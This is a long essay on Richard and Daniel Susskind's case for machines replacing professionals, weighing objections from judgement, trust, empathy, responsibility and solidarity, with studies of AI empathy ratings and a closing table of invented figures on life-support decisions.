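# Richard Susskind on the moral limits to replacing professionals with machines

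## The Susskinds' case for replacing professionals, and the question it raises

Richard Susskind is a British writer on law and technology, and his son Daniel is an economist who studies how machines affect work. In 2015 they published *The Future of the Professions*, a book about doctors, lawyers, teachers, accountants, architects, journalists, management consultants and the clergy. Their main claim is that in the long run people will "neither need nor want professionals" to work as they did in the twentieth century (quoted from the opening pages in Tony Bates, 2016, *Book Review: The Future of the Professions, Including Teaching*). They argue that machines will take over many of the tasks and that most people will get better help as a result. Since 2015 they have also asked whether people should keep doing some tasks even when a machine could do them.

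Richard came to the subject through law. He wrote an Oxford doctorate on artificial intelligence and law in the 1980s, predicted in *The Future of Law* (1996) that lawyers and clients would communicate mainly by email, and later advised the Lord Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary of England and Wales, on technology. Daniel worked on policy in Downing Street before he turned to academic economics. His books include *A World Without Work* and a new one on education and jobs in an age of AI, which The Irish Times covered in *What Should My Children Do? by Daniel Susskind* (2026). In a joint lecture at Gresham College in London, Susskind and Susskind's *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?* (2017), Daniel explained how the two came to work together. After Richard's talks to lawyers, the occasional doctor or architect would tell him that all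 of it applied to them too.

### The grand bargain

The book starts from the question of why professions exist. In *The Future of the Professions*, a paper for the American Philosophical Society that shares the book's title, Susskind and Susskind (2018) answer that no one can know everything. Most people cannot treat their own illness or conduct their own lawsuit, so they go to someone with what the Susskinds call practical expertise, which covers knowledge, experience, skill and know-how.

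While expertise was found mainly in print and in the heads of people who had studied it, society put trained specialists in charge of it through what the Susskinds call the grand bargain. Each profession got the right, often exclusive, to provide certain services, and controlled access to its own body of knowledge. Welcome to the Jungle's *The Future of the Professions by Richard and Daniel Susskind* quotes the book's passage on the terms. The professions promise to keep their knowledge current, train and vet their members, enforce standards and put clients' interests before their own. In return, society gives them trust, a fair wage, independence and status. The bargain is a way of describing an arrangement that varies by profession and by country, not a contract that anyone signed.

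If the professions exist to get expertise to people who lack it, as the Susskinds hold, then a better means of doing so could replace them. The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix (2018), in *Computer systems fit for the legal profession?*, objects that the Susskinds have explained experts in general and left out what distinguishes the professions. Carpenters and mountain guides also know things that their customers do not, but they are not counted as members of a profession. In her view, professionals differ from other experts because they have a special responsibility towards people left vulnerable by grave illness, divorce or a criminal charge. On that account, a cheaper supplier of expertise might still fail to fulfil the profession's purpose.

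The Susskinds then argue that the bargain has stopped working. In 2018 they gave four reasons. Most people cannot afford a first-rate professional, and many cannot afford any. The methods are antiquated. The work is opaque, sometimes on purpose (they point to the oak panelling, wigs and arcane language of a British court). And the professions underperform, by which the Susskinds mean that the best expertise is scarce and reaches only a lucky few, not that most professionals are bad at their jobs. Delacroix quotes two further charges from the 2015 book, that the professions are "disempowering" because they discourage people from handling their own problems, and that they are open to ethical challenge.

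Delacroix grants that there is plenty of evidence for the general verdict. But it is mostly evidence of unmet need, which on its own would equally support training more doctors or paying for more legal aid. To justify replacing professionals, the Susskinds also have to show that technology can supply the expertise instead.

### Jobs, tasks and task encroachment

The Susskinds see two futures for the professions. In one, professionals use technology to do their traditional work more efficiently, as when a doctor talks to patients by video or an architect designs bigger buildings on a computer. In the other, machines take over the work, either alone or operated by people very different from doctors or architects. The Susskinds expect the two to coexist for some time and the second to dominate in the long run.

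The Susskinds do not expect machines to replace professionals all at once. *The Economist* illustrated its review of their book with "Professor Dr Robot QC", a robot with a lawyer's wig, a stethoscope and a ledger, and the Susskinds have used the picture as an example of how not to think about the subject. A job consists of many tasks, and many of them turn out to be routine when looked at separately. The bank J. P. Morgan has a program that scans commercial loan agreements in seconds, work that by one estimate took lawyers 360,000 hours, but it does none of the lawyers' other work. On eBay, people settle sixty million disputes a year online without lawyers, fifty-two million of them without a human mediator either.

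Machines do not always take over a task alone. The Susskinds' 2018 paper describes six alternatives to the traditional way of supplying expertise, only one of which dispenses with human experts altogether. For example, a nurse with a diagnostic system may do work that once required a specialist, and patients compare symptoms and treatments with one another on a website. In an article printed in the newspaper *BusinessMirror*, the Susskinds expect "less-expert people, new types of experts and high-performing systems" to replace most professionals within decades.

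The law professor Frank Pasquale, in *Automating the Professions?*, reads the book more starkly, as a forecast that nearly all professions are heading for near-complete automation. That is too strong for the medium run, for which the Susskinds predict redeployment rather than mass unemployment and list thirteen new roles, from data scientist to "digital security guard". But Pasquale is nearly right about the long run, since Daniel also told the Gresham audience that the range of things at which people can compete with machines will only shrink.

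Daniel Susskind calls this narrowing task encroachment. In *What Will Remain for People to Do?* (2025), he describes it as a process in which technologies "gradually, unpredictably, but relentlessly" take on tasks that people once did. Economists used to draw a fixed line between what machines could and could not do. In an influential 2003 paper, David Autor and colleagues argued that machines could do routine tasks, whose rules people can spell out, but not tasks that rest on knowledge people cannot put into words. Medical diagnosis was placed in the second group until machines began to match doctors at it. Daniel advises against drawing such lines and suggests assuming that encroachment will continue, in the limit until machines can do every economically useful task more productively than people, which is what he means by artificial general intelligence (AGI).

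So many failed attempts to set limits on what machines can do are a good reason to distrust the next one, but they do not prove that no limit exists. Daniel presents encroachment as a useful starting assumption. He also distinguishes what machines can do from what people will use them for. Robots can already fold laundry more productively than a human cleaner, for example, but the cleaner is still cheaper.

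### The AI fallacy

Many professionals reply that their work is too subtle for anyone to write down as rules. Richard once shared their assumption that machines could only follow rules people had written down, and he built a system that way. From 1986 to 1988 he worked with Phillip Capper, the leading expert on the Latent Damage Act, a British statute about when it becomes too late to sue. They turned Capper's knowledge into a huge decision tree, which reduced hours of research to minutes. The user answered basic questions, the answers selected one of more than two million paths, and the program gave the date after which the claim could no longer be brought.

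However, the method could capture only what an expert could explain, and a chess grandmaster who tries to explain his best moves soon appeals to intuition and experience. So Richard and others in the field thought that no program would beat the world champion.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, though its builders had not worked out how he thought. Deep Blue could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great human player explores about 100 in a turn, and at that speed brute-force search could substitute for insight. The Susskinds concluded that it is a mistake to believe a machine can match an expert only by copying how the expert thinks. They call this mistake the AI fallacy. Patrick Winston, one of the early AI researchers, wrote to them that "there are lots of ways of being smart that aren't smart like us". One of their medical examples is a skin-cancer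 system from Stanford University that looks for similarities between a photograph of a lesion and 129,450 past cases. It is as accurate as leading dermatologists without following their reasoning.

The point is sound, and it refutes the common argument that no machine will ever do a task if the people who do it cannot explain how. The Susskinds go on to use it against professionals' claims for their judgement. But it gives no positive reason to think that a machine will succeed at any particular task. Chess is also an unusually favourable example, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so it is easy to ignore how the winner got there. Whether we can ignore how a result was reached in a courtroom or a hospital depends on what people go there for.

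### Outcome-thinking

Richard Susskind (2018) thinks that people who insist clients will always need a trusted human adviser are confusing means with ends. In *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'*, he recalls opening a 2017 talk to two thousand neurosurgeons by telling them that patients don't really want neurosurgeons. Patients want health, he said, and for certain problems a neurosurgeon is the best way to get it today. He predicted that in fifty years people will probably find it remarkable that anyone used to cut heads open, because non-invasive treatments will have replaced surgery. He applies the same reasoning to other professions. Litigants want a fair and final end to their dispute, and courts are one way to provide it. He told a group of British generals that citizens want security, not soldiers.

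He then imagines an affordable vaccine that prevents all cancers. He suspects nobody would restrict it to protect the livelihood and self-esteem of oncologists, and he writes that "it is not the purpose of ill health to keep doctors employed." He chose oncologists as his example because they do so much good.

In the same essay Richard calls task-based thinking "deeply flawed", which is odd because a book he co-wrote breaks jobs into tasks. He is criticizing professionals who list today's tasks, find that machines cannot do most of them, and feel safe. He agrees that a robot advocate is a very long way off. But if the parties send their evidence and arguments electronically to a human judge, who sends back a decision, nobody needs the advocate's speech, and the task disappears without a machine taking it over. The father's argument and the son's therefore fit together better than Richard's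 phrase suggests, since task encroachment covers the work that machines take on and outcome-thinking adds the work that disappears.

Richard still holds this view. According to Publishers Weekly's *How to Think About AI*, his 2025 book divides people into process-thinkers, who are interested in how AI works, and outcome-thinkers, who care about what it can accomplish. Neil Rose (2026) reports in *Susskind: Judgement will not save lawyers from march of AI* that, in the anniversary edition of *The Future of Law*, Richard finds it "not at all clear what unique value conventional lawyers would contribute" once AGI arrives.

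Richard's vaccine example supports his argument less than he wants it to. The example pits doctors' interests against patients' interests, and the patients' should come first. Nobody values chemotherapy for its own sake, so if it disappeared, only the people who make their living from it would lose out. The difficult cases are those where the person receiving the service, or the public, has some reason to want a human being there. Richard concedes that such cases are conceivable, though he struggles to find examples.

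### The question of what machines ought not to do

He and Daniel have been asking about such cases since 2015. The notice for their Oxford talk that November, *The future of the professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2015), included the question "what tasks should be reserved exclusively for people". In the 2018 paper, this became the first of two moral questions, whether people should reserve any tasks "that machines ought not to perform, even if they can". Their test cases are passing a life sentence and turning off a life-support machine, and they call for public debate on where the limits should lie. Their second question is who ought to own and control practical expertise once the professions no longer guard it.

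The words "even if they can" rule out the reply that a machine would get the sentence wrong. Suppose its sentences are as fair as a judge's, or fairer. Anyone who thinks as Richard urged the neurosurgeons to think will find it hard to say what is still missing. The Susskinds face the same difficulty in their book. To readers who feared the loss of trustworthy professionals they replied, in a line that Delacroix singles out, "Our primary need is only for a reliable outcome." Bates says he differs from the Susskinds on a basic philosophical point, because they care more about outcomes, preferably cheaper ones, than about how people achieve them.

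Jennifer Miller, who reviewed the book for LSE, noticed that the Susskinds answer one objection after another with the same cost-benefit argument, that the gain from wider access outweighs whatever is lost. That argument has moral force, because if a machine could give good legal or medical help to people who now get none, anyone who reserves the task for professionals has to justify leaving those people without help.

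Daniel has stated the difficulty more exactly than the critics. In *What Will Remain for People to Do?* he separates outcome-based moral theories, which consider only how well a task turns out, from process-based ones, which also give moral weight to how it is done and by whom. He writes that someone who holds only an outcome-based theory would have no moral objection to automating a task that machines do better. So anyone who answers yes to the Susskinds' first question has to accept that process matters morally, but Richard has spent years telling professionals to stop fixating on process.

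Richard might reply that outcome-thinking concerns what clients will buy rather than what society owes people. A defendant is not the court's customer, and a patient on life support often cannot choose anything. That reply would work if he only predicted markets, but he also says that he favours the interests of patients over those of doctors. He accepts that philosophers might describe his view as consequentialism, the position that only results count morally.

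It is also doubtful that clients want only outcomes. Daniel points out that human chess is more popular than ever, even though computers now play far better than any person, because spectators care who is playing as well as who wins. But such preferences can change. The claim that a machine ought not to turn off life support needs a reason that would hold even if nobody minded a machine doing it.

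## Whether judgement, trust and empathy require a human professional

Professionals who accept that machines will do much of their work usually say that clients will still need them for their judgement, trustworthiness or empathy. If one of these requires a human being, machines can't take over that part of the work, so there is no need to ask whether they should. The Susskinds respond to all three objections by asking what the quality is for and whether a machine could achieve the same thing by other means.

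### Judgement

Susskind and Susskind argued in 2018 that "How could a machine ever exercise judgment?" is the wrong question. Many professionals argue that no machine could, since they can't reduce their own judgement to rules. The Susskinds would first ask what problem judgement solves, and the common answer in their research was uncertainty. People consult a professional when the facts are unclear, or when they don't know enough to tell what kind of problem they have. The Susskinds then ask whether a machine could handle uncertainty better than a person, and answer that in many cases "of course it can".

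The Susskinds' main example was again the Stanford skin-cancer system. Delacroix explains that developers give such a system photographs of lesions, each labelled as cancerous or not, and it searches for a function that maps the pixels to the labels. The Susskinds also cite a program that predicts US Supreme Court decisions from two centuries of cases, though it has no understanding of law. According to Delacroix, about 70% of its predictions on whether the court would reverse the decision under review were correct.

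Each of those systems did one narrow task. Richard now applies the argument to AI in general. In his new chapter for *The Future of Law*, as Rose reports, he says that asking whether AI can make judgements is like asking "whether submarines can swim or planes can flap their wings". He argues that machines handle uncertainty with "oceans of data", while people have only "modest mini-databases of personal experience", and so "the judgement objection falls away". In 2018 he and his son said that machines could handle uncertainty better "in many cases". In 2026 Richard says that machines can "manifestly and absolutely" handle it.

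The 2018 version is right about skin lesions, where there is a fact to discover and more data helps to discover it, but not all uncertainty is like this. In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) distinguish epistemic uncertainty, a gap in knowledge that more information could fill, from hermeneutic uncertainty, where people can legitimately interpret the same situation in several ways. They treat ethical uncertainty as a kind of hermeneutic uncertainty, which exists because human values are unfinished and still changing. A doctor can put a number on epistemic uncertainty, for instance by saying that an infection is 70% likely to be bacterial.

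Their main example is a patient who keeps coming back with vague, shifting complaints that might point to domestic abuse. A program could estimate the probability of each disease, and perhaps of abuse. The doctor still has to decide whether to ask the patient directly, since disclosure carries risks, and what to write in the record. Data on how such conversations have gone would help her, but she could not determine from it how much risk to the patient's safety is worth taking for the sake of the truth.

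*Beyond Quantification* does not mention the Susskinds, but it exposes a gap in their argument. They move from "judgement handles uncertainty" to "machines handle uncertainty", but their examples don't show machines handling every kind of uncertainty that judgement does. A machine could still help the doctor. Delacroix and colleagues draft a message that a system might show her, which suggests looking at family dynamics and giving the patient more time to talk. Today's language models can easily write such a message, and can set out the case for and against asking. The open question is who should decide when the considerations conflict. Richard's submarine comparison doesn't help to answer it, because everyone agrees what a submarine is supposed to do.

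Pasquale thinks such conflicts are why professionals have autonomy. A lawyer must fight for the client and also serve the court. A doctor may have to choose between a longer life and a better one, and a teacher between helping a disruptive pupil and protecting the rest of the class. Such work has no single measure of success, so "task definition is a critical part of the job itself". One of his examples, from American health insurance, is whether it is too much to ask a policyholder to travel 25 miles, or 50, to see a gastroenterologist.

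Parts of his review are badly out of date. He expected open-ended laws and conflicts of rights to remain too difficult to automate for the foreseeable future, but language models can now produce fluent arguments about both. A model could give a well-reasoned answer to the gastroenterologist question. But the insurer and the policyholder want different answers, and neither has to accept the model's answer just because it is well reasoned.

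It may even be a mistake to try to remove uncertainty from the law. Delacroix points out that if a program predicts that a case will fail, the case will probably never reach court. Yet the law often changes only after a series of losing cases has attracted growing dissent. A program trained on past decisions could therefore be accurate partly because people who trusted it stopped bringing the cases that would have proved it wrong.

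### Trust

Some readers of the 2015 book feared that without the professions people would fall into the hands of quacks. In a passage that Delacroix quotes, the Susskinds answered by distinguishing two senses of trust: a strong sense, in which clients trust a professional's good character and unselfish motives, and a weaker one, in which they trust only that the work will be reliable. They hold that people primarily need the weaker kind. They suggest that the professions acquired their reputation for good character as "a useful way to signal their reliability to others".

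If so, better evidence of reliability would make the signal unnecessary. A patient can't inspect a surgeon's character, but a hospital can test a diagnostic program on thousands of old cases and publish the error rate. The Susskinds are even willing to assume that professional work has a special moral character and that market norms would degrade it. They call that loss "a price worth paying", because the professions provide some of society's most important services and too few people can get them.

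Delacroix replies that the Susskinds never say what they are giving up. Her answer rests on a special vulnerability that she thinks sets the clients of professionals apart. Clients of lawyers and doctors may be in no greater danger than a climber whose life depends on a mountain guide, but they also face a threat to their sense of who they are. Someone accused of murder may feel that the label "murderer" has replaced everything else about her and that she has no say in the matter. A professional who treats her as a file or a child makes this worse.

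Delacroix thinks this would be wrong even if the legal work were excellent, because it threatens moral equality, the equal worth people have regardless of their traits or status. She argues that the Susskinds are giving up equal respect to gain equal access to expertise, and that this is unnecessary if designers build systems that help professionals meet their responsibility to clients.

Delacroix argues convincingly that clients need more than a reliable outcome, but it is less clear that they need a human being to provide the rest. She concedes that there is little sign of growing ethical awareness among professionals, and she notes that the Susskinds' complaint about "disempowering" professions resembles hers. A program that explains a criminal charge at any hour and answers the same question ten times without impatience might leave a defendant feeling more in control than a hurried solicitor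 would. To exclude such a program, Delacroix would need to add that respect counts only when it comes from someone capable of it. Defendants who cannot get a lawyer currently receive neither the respect nor the expertise.

Pasquale has a different objection, about whose interests the adviser serves. He accuses the Susskinds of confusing the professional's role with the delivery of expertise, and so of overlooking self-governance. He says professionals work primarily with clients or patients, not for bosses or shareholders. Firms that sell automated advice do have shareholders, and they often keep their data and code as trade secrets. Suppose a company that does business with landlords also sells a program that advises tenants. The program could be right nearly every time and still steer tenants away from the claims that cost landlords most, and no tenant would be able to tell.

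Susskind and Susskind warn that large technology companies could become the new gatekeepers of expertise, which they call "a significant threat". They discuss this as a question about ownership, separate from trust, but it also weakens their reply about trust, because a client needs an outcome that reliably serves the client's interests. Human professionals, such as lawyers who bill by the hour, also have conflicts of interest. The remedy might therefore be a legal duty of loyalty on whoever runs the machine, which would not require a human adviser.

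### Empathy

Doctors say the personal touch is critical to diagnosis, lawyers say they must sit down with a client to understand the trouble, and teachers say pupils learn best in person. Daniel, applying his father's outcome-thinking, answers that they often confuse the traditional process with the outcome people want. Automated checkouts have replaced friendly cashiers, and tax software has replaced the accountant's personal touch. Some systems can reportedly tell real pain from faked pain from a person's face. Rose reports that Richard expects even family law to be run "differently, but sensitively" with the help of machines that detect and express emotion.

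Daniel does not think this settles the question of empathy. He and his father distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. In his view, machines already do well at cognitive empathy, often better than people, but have made no progress on affective empathy. He expects none unless someone builds a machine that is in some sense conscious.

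Susskind's example is a person at the end of life. Suppose a machine controls her pain, detects when she is frightened, and says things that calm her. If all she wants is to die well, she has what she wants. But she may want somebody to feel what she is going through, and the machine can't give her that because it feels nothing. Better software would improve its words but wouldn't change this. If the machine persuaded her that it felt her suffering, she would be comforted by a falsehood.

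The example makes a persuasive case for human company, but a weaker one for professionals. A tired nurse may understand the patient perfectly and feel very little, while a sister or an old friend may feel a great deal. Daniel's two kinds of empathy also leave out concern. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) count three components of empathy: sharing an experience, taking the other's perspective, and concern, which includes the wish to relieve the suffering. Many dying people would not want a daughter to share their pain, but they might still want her to care about it. Without feelings or motives of its own, a machine cannot do that either.

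### What ratings of AI empathy measure

Researchers have repeatedly asked people to compare the empathy of written replies from chatbots and clinicians. The best-known early study, by John Ayers and colleagues in 2023, used 195 patients' questions from an online forum. According to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), clinicians who did not know the source of each answer rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) found fifteen such comparisons and pooled the results of thirteen. In the pooled results, chatbots scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than clinicians for empathy, or about two points on a ten-point scale.

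Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested how much a reply's supposed author affects its rating. They took 65 questions and their replies from Ayers's study and showed each of 1,454 American adults one question with one reply. Each reply came from a chatbot or a physician, and the researchers told participants, truly or falsely, that one or the other had written it. Participants imagined being the patient and rated the reply from 1 to 5.

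| Who wrote the reply | Who participants thought wrote it | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 |

Raters scored a reply about a third of a point lower for empathy when they believed a chatbot had written it. Replies actually written by the chatbot scored about a full point higher than the physicians', so they still came out ahead when both were openly labelled. The comparison favours the chatbot, though, because the physicians were anonymous volunteers answering strangers on a forum, and separate coders who did not know the source found their replies far more hurried.

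Other studies have also found a penalty for the AI label. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) cites nine studies with 6,282 participants in which people found the same AI replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. Part of the penalty may reflect the value people place on affective empathy. But in the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, the label lowered trust at least as much as it lowered perceived empathy, and it also lowered ratings of the information's quality, so part of the penalty may just be doubt about whether chatbots know medicine.

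Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine a painful event, such as arriving to tell their father how much they care about him and learning that he has died in his sleep. Participants then picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the labels were accurate. They chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time in the first three of the four experiments, but they rated the AI replies higher, by more than 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale in the first two. The gap shrank to about 0.2 when the researchers used human replies selected for quality, some of them written by trained crisis responders.

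A more recent study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), is closer to Daniel's deathbed example. Thirty health professionals rated the empathy of written explanations about end-of-life intensive care. An estimated 43.0% of the physicians' texts and 42.1% of the AI's scored 4 or more, compared with 85.2% of the AI drafts that a physician had revised. If that result holds elsewhere, hospitals that want the most empathetic explanations should have physicians revise AI drafts.

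All these ratings are of written text. A rater can judge whether a reply acknowledges the patient's feelings and responds to them, which is cognitive empathy and its expression. Health care usually defines empathy this way, according to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026), a plan for a review of the research, and AI can plausibly meet that definition. But even the highest rating cannot establish that the writer, whether AI or physician, felt anything. The studies therefore support Daniel's claim about cognitive empathy but do not test his claim about affective empathy.

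### Why Daniel expects the preference to weaken

Daniel classes the wish for felt empathy as a preference limit, meaning that a task stays with people because customers prefer a person to do it. He compares it to the taste for hand-tailored suits and human athletes. He thinks such limits can give way, because hardly anyone prefers a human process no matter how much better the alternative becomes. A patient who likes having a human doctor may accept slightly worse diagnoses, but probably not much worse ones. Tastes may also shift towards machines. Daniel imagines listeners who come to value a piece of music because a machine made it by drawing on more human experience than any composer could have. Similarly, some dying patients might prefer a listener they cannot upset or exhaust.

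The choices that Wenger and colleagues recorded fit Susskind's view that the preference for a human is real but moderate, though people choosing between decks of cards had little at stake. A dying person's wish for human sympathy may be harder to overcome than a patient's preference for a human diagnosis. A better diagnosis gives the patient more of what she went to the doctor for, but better pain relief does not give the dying person more sympathy. She might still give up that sympathy for better relief if the pain were bad enough.

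If wanting a human companion while dying is only a preference, a hospital could offer one to patients who want it and a machine to everyone else, and no one would have grounds for complaint. Anyone who objects because they think we owe the dying a human presence, whether or not they ask for it, is appealing to a duty rather than to patients' preferences.

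## Moral responsibility and decisions of life and death

Richard Susskind and his son often give two examples of decisions that people may have a duty to make themselves, turning off a life-support machine and passing a life sentence. They have said less about either decision than one would expect from how often they mention them.

### What the Susskinds say about the two examples

Richard mentioned both examples in an interview with the Jewish Chronicle when the book came out. Abrams (2015), in *No more apprentices. The robots are coming for your jobs*, writes that father and son "draw a line" at handing over moral capacity. Richard himself is quoted making a weaker claim, that "you'd like humans to be involved somewhere." An engineer who writes the software would meet that condition, as would a judge who signs a machine's draft. Stern (2025), in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, cites reports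 that Chinese courts have used a platform called Phoenix in more than 15,000 cases. Its tasks include drafting judgments, which the judge then reviews and signs.

By 2018, American courts already used software to help judges with parole decisions, and some systems could rival leading physicians at diagnosis. That year Susskind and Susskind asked, but did not answer, whether we would be comfortable if similar systems passed life sentences or turned off life support. In both examples the machine moves from advising to deciding.

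They had introduced the examples by asking what machines *ought* not to do, which is a different question from what people are comfortable with machines doing. Richard told Abrams that he hoped for a public debate like the one that followed the Warnock inquiry into assisted reproduction in the 1980s. In vitro fertilisation made many people uneasy then and is routine now, but neither the unease nor its fading showed whether it was right.

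Richard returned to machine judges in *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019), though most of the book is about human judges who decide cases online from written evidence. The philosopher John Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, quotes him as asking "whether machines can deliver decisions at the standard of human judges or higher" by using their own capabilities. Here Richard applies outcome-thinking to judges. Blechová and Loutocký (2020), in a review that shares the book's title, report that he discusses the moral boundaries of replacing judges but does not clearly answer whether machines can replace them.

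They also complain that he ignores the moral boundaries of systems that only predict how a case will end. This complaint seems stronger given that he said in a 2020 lecture that such predictions might one day become binding determinations, according to Legal Futures' *Susskind advocates role of AI in transforming courts*. However, his boldest statements in the lecture were about low-value civil claims, where much less is at stake than in a case that could end in a life sentence.

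### The argument for a moral limit

Daniel's 2025 paper on the work that will remain for people has a section on moral limits. He doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it needs four premises:

1. Judged by results alone, a machine could make the decision at least as well as a person.
2. Something would still be missing, because the machine lacks a quality that a human decision-maker has.
3. That quality matters morally for its own sake, and not only because it leads to better decisions.
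4. In this kind of decision, it matters enough to justify giving up the better results.

If all four claims are true, a person should decide even when the machine would do better. Someone with an outcome-based moral theory will reject the claim that the quality matters for its own sake.

Many objections to AI judges don't reach that disagreement, because they deny that the machine's results would be good enough. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023), for example, argues that the measure of morally acceptable law is so contested that it is extremely hard to tell whether a model makes good moral decisions. The paper would leave such decisions to human experts "at the moment". That is a sensible reason for caution, but it would no longer apply if somebody devised a test that everyone accepted.

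Some people also want a human to decide because they can follow a human's reasons. Daniel treats this as an appeal to outcomes and expects it to fail. Doctors, like chess grandmasters, soon fall back on intuition when explaining their decisions, and an AI might one day give clearer reasons. Kristina Stern, a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, adds that the public accepts jury verdicts even though juries give no reasons. Stern suggests that the real problem with automated judgment may be that it lacks the "human and moral framework" people associate with justice.

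Daniel lists three accounts of what a machine would lack: the capacity for moral judgement, responsibility for the decision, and solidarity with the person the decision affects.

### Moral judgement

On the Kantian view, people are rational creatures with a unique capacity for moral judgement, which a machine could imitate but not reproduce. The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks this difference need not matter in court. As Tasioulas reports, Volokh would let a program replace judges if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas replies that such a program might *conform* to the law without *complying* with it, meaning that its decisions would match the rules without being guided by them.

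Kant distinguished between acting in accordance with duty and acting from duty. If a program ended treatment in exactly the cases where a conscientious doctor would, its decisions would conform to morality, but nobody would have judged it right to let the patients die.

That difference is real, but it is less clear that the patient has a claim to the missing judgement. A doctor who mechanically follows a sound hospital protocol has not exercised moral judgement either. We might think less of the doctor, but it is hard to say what the patient has lost.

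In England and Wales, the law requires a life sentence for murder, so the judge can choose only the minimum term. If it would still be wrong for a machine to pronounce the life sentence, the reason can't be that choosing it takes moral judgement.

The Kantian view also favours rational beings, whatever they are made of, so a Kantian would have no reason to exclude a machine if it ever acquired the capacity for moral judgement. Today's language models argue fluently about ethics, but this doesn't prove that they have that capacity, and philosophers disagree about what would. The argument therefore supports, at most, reserving some decisions for beings that can judge morally, of which people are the only clear examples for now.

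### Responsibility

A family can ask the doctor who turned off life support why she did it, and a court can hold her liable, but nobody can question a program or hold it liable in the same sense. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. The makers of a learning machine can't predict everything it will do, and its operators can't control it closely enough, so it may cause harm for which no one can fairly be blamed.

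But a person can be responsible for a system without making each of its decisions. Suppose a hospital's medical director lets a program decide when to withdraw treatment. She approves the criteria, tests the program on past cases, reviews its decisions every week and can suspend it. If she skimped on the testing, she is to blame for the deaths that follow. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who work on building ethics into machines, favour this kind of arrangement. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they say that the people who designed and built a machine should be blamed for its unethical behaviour. They also recommend keeping humans in the loop where people disagree about the ethics, which would include many decisions about life support.

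Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took a compatible view in their 2018 account of "meaningful human control", which they developed partly with autonomous weapons in mind. For a system to be under such control, it must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision.

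The difficult case is when the director did everything right and the program still ended the life of someone who would have recovered, because no one is to blame. But careful doctors also make blameless mistakes, and we don't conclude that doctors should stop making decisions. The hospital can still investigate, apologise and pay compensation.

But the family gets a different explanation when a program makes the decision. A doctor can tell them why she made this decision about their mother. The director can explain why she trusted the program and pass on the reasons it generated, but she never considered their mother. If the family has a right to hear from someone who did, a person must make each decision. That right would require more than having someone responsible, since the director already is.

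Some philosophers would welcome a gap in responsibility here. John Danaher argued in 2022 that handing a tragic choice to a machine can relieve people of a heavy moral and psychological burden. Parents who have to agree to end a child's treatment may be troubled by the decision for the rest of their lives, even if it was right. Some would be grateful to leave it to a machine, but others would feel that they had abandoned the child by doing so.

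Responsibility is a good reason to require a named person with real authority over the system, but a weak reason to require a human to decide every case.

### Solidarity

Daniel takes the idea of solidarity from Tasioulas (2023), an earlier version of Tasioulas's chapter. Tasioulas thinks that when one human being judges another, their shared rational nature and opportunity to exercise it create a solidarity between them. The judge lives under the same law as the defendant and could, in principle, have stood in the dock. She also has a life that she could lose to prison. This is close to Delacroix's concern that an accused person needs equal respect as well as good legal work.

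A program could sentence defendants more consistently than any judge, but better engineering would not give it a life to lose. Solidarity is therefore the most promising of Daniel's three grounds for a moral limit that doesn't depend on how well machines perform.

But a defendant who depends on a judge's discretion is also in another person's power. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, start from theories on which freedom and equality consist in the absence of human domination and hierarchy. They argue that governments can come closer to both by using automated systems to avoid human discretion. Judges also don't always use their discretion well, and a defendant who gets a longer sentence as a result may not feel much solidarity. Tasioulas, drawing on Cass Sunstein and his co-authors, gives the example of a judge whose decisions vary with whether their football team lost at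 the weekend.

On the other hand, people would still have power over the defendant if a machine replaced the judge. Stern quotes a United Nations expert's warning that governments and private companies could undermine judicial independence by influencing the design of courts' AI systems. A defendant can at least see a human judge and appeal against her decisions.

Solidarity is a much better reason for having a human pass a life sentence than for having a human withdraw life support. A doctor deciding whether to withdraw treatment has to work out whether the patient can recover and what she would have wanted. The doctor isn't judging the patient, who is often unconscious and can't exercise her rational nature at all. Her family may want somebody to share their grief, but a nurse or chaplain can offer that affective empathy without having made the decision.

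Tasioulas does not treat his case as conclusive, even for courts. In the abstract of the 2023 version, he writes that explainability, answerability and reciprocity do not by themselves show that AI can never properly replace human judges in any context. He thinks they reveal the potential drawbacks of doing so, which leaves open the possibility that the benefits are greater.

### How good would the machine have to be?

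Daniel tests a moral limit by asking whether it would hold however good machines became. He argues that if its defenders give results any weight, then at some level of performance the results must outweigh the reasons for keeping a person. Only a limit based purely on process, under which results count for nothing, could pass this test.

The table illustrates this with invented figures for life support. It assumes that the only error is to turn off support for a patient who would have recovered, and that everything else is equal. It lists errors per 1,000 decisions and who should decide according to three people. The first cares only about results. The second has a mixed view and would accept up to ten extra deaths per 1,000 decisions to have a doctor decide. The third cares only about the process.

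| Doctors' errors (invented) | Machine's errors (invented) | Results only | Mixed view | Process only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |
| 20 | 15 | Machine | Doctor | Doctor |
| 20 | 5 | Machine | Machine | Doctor |
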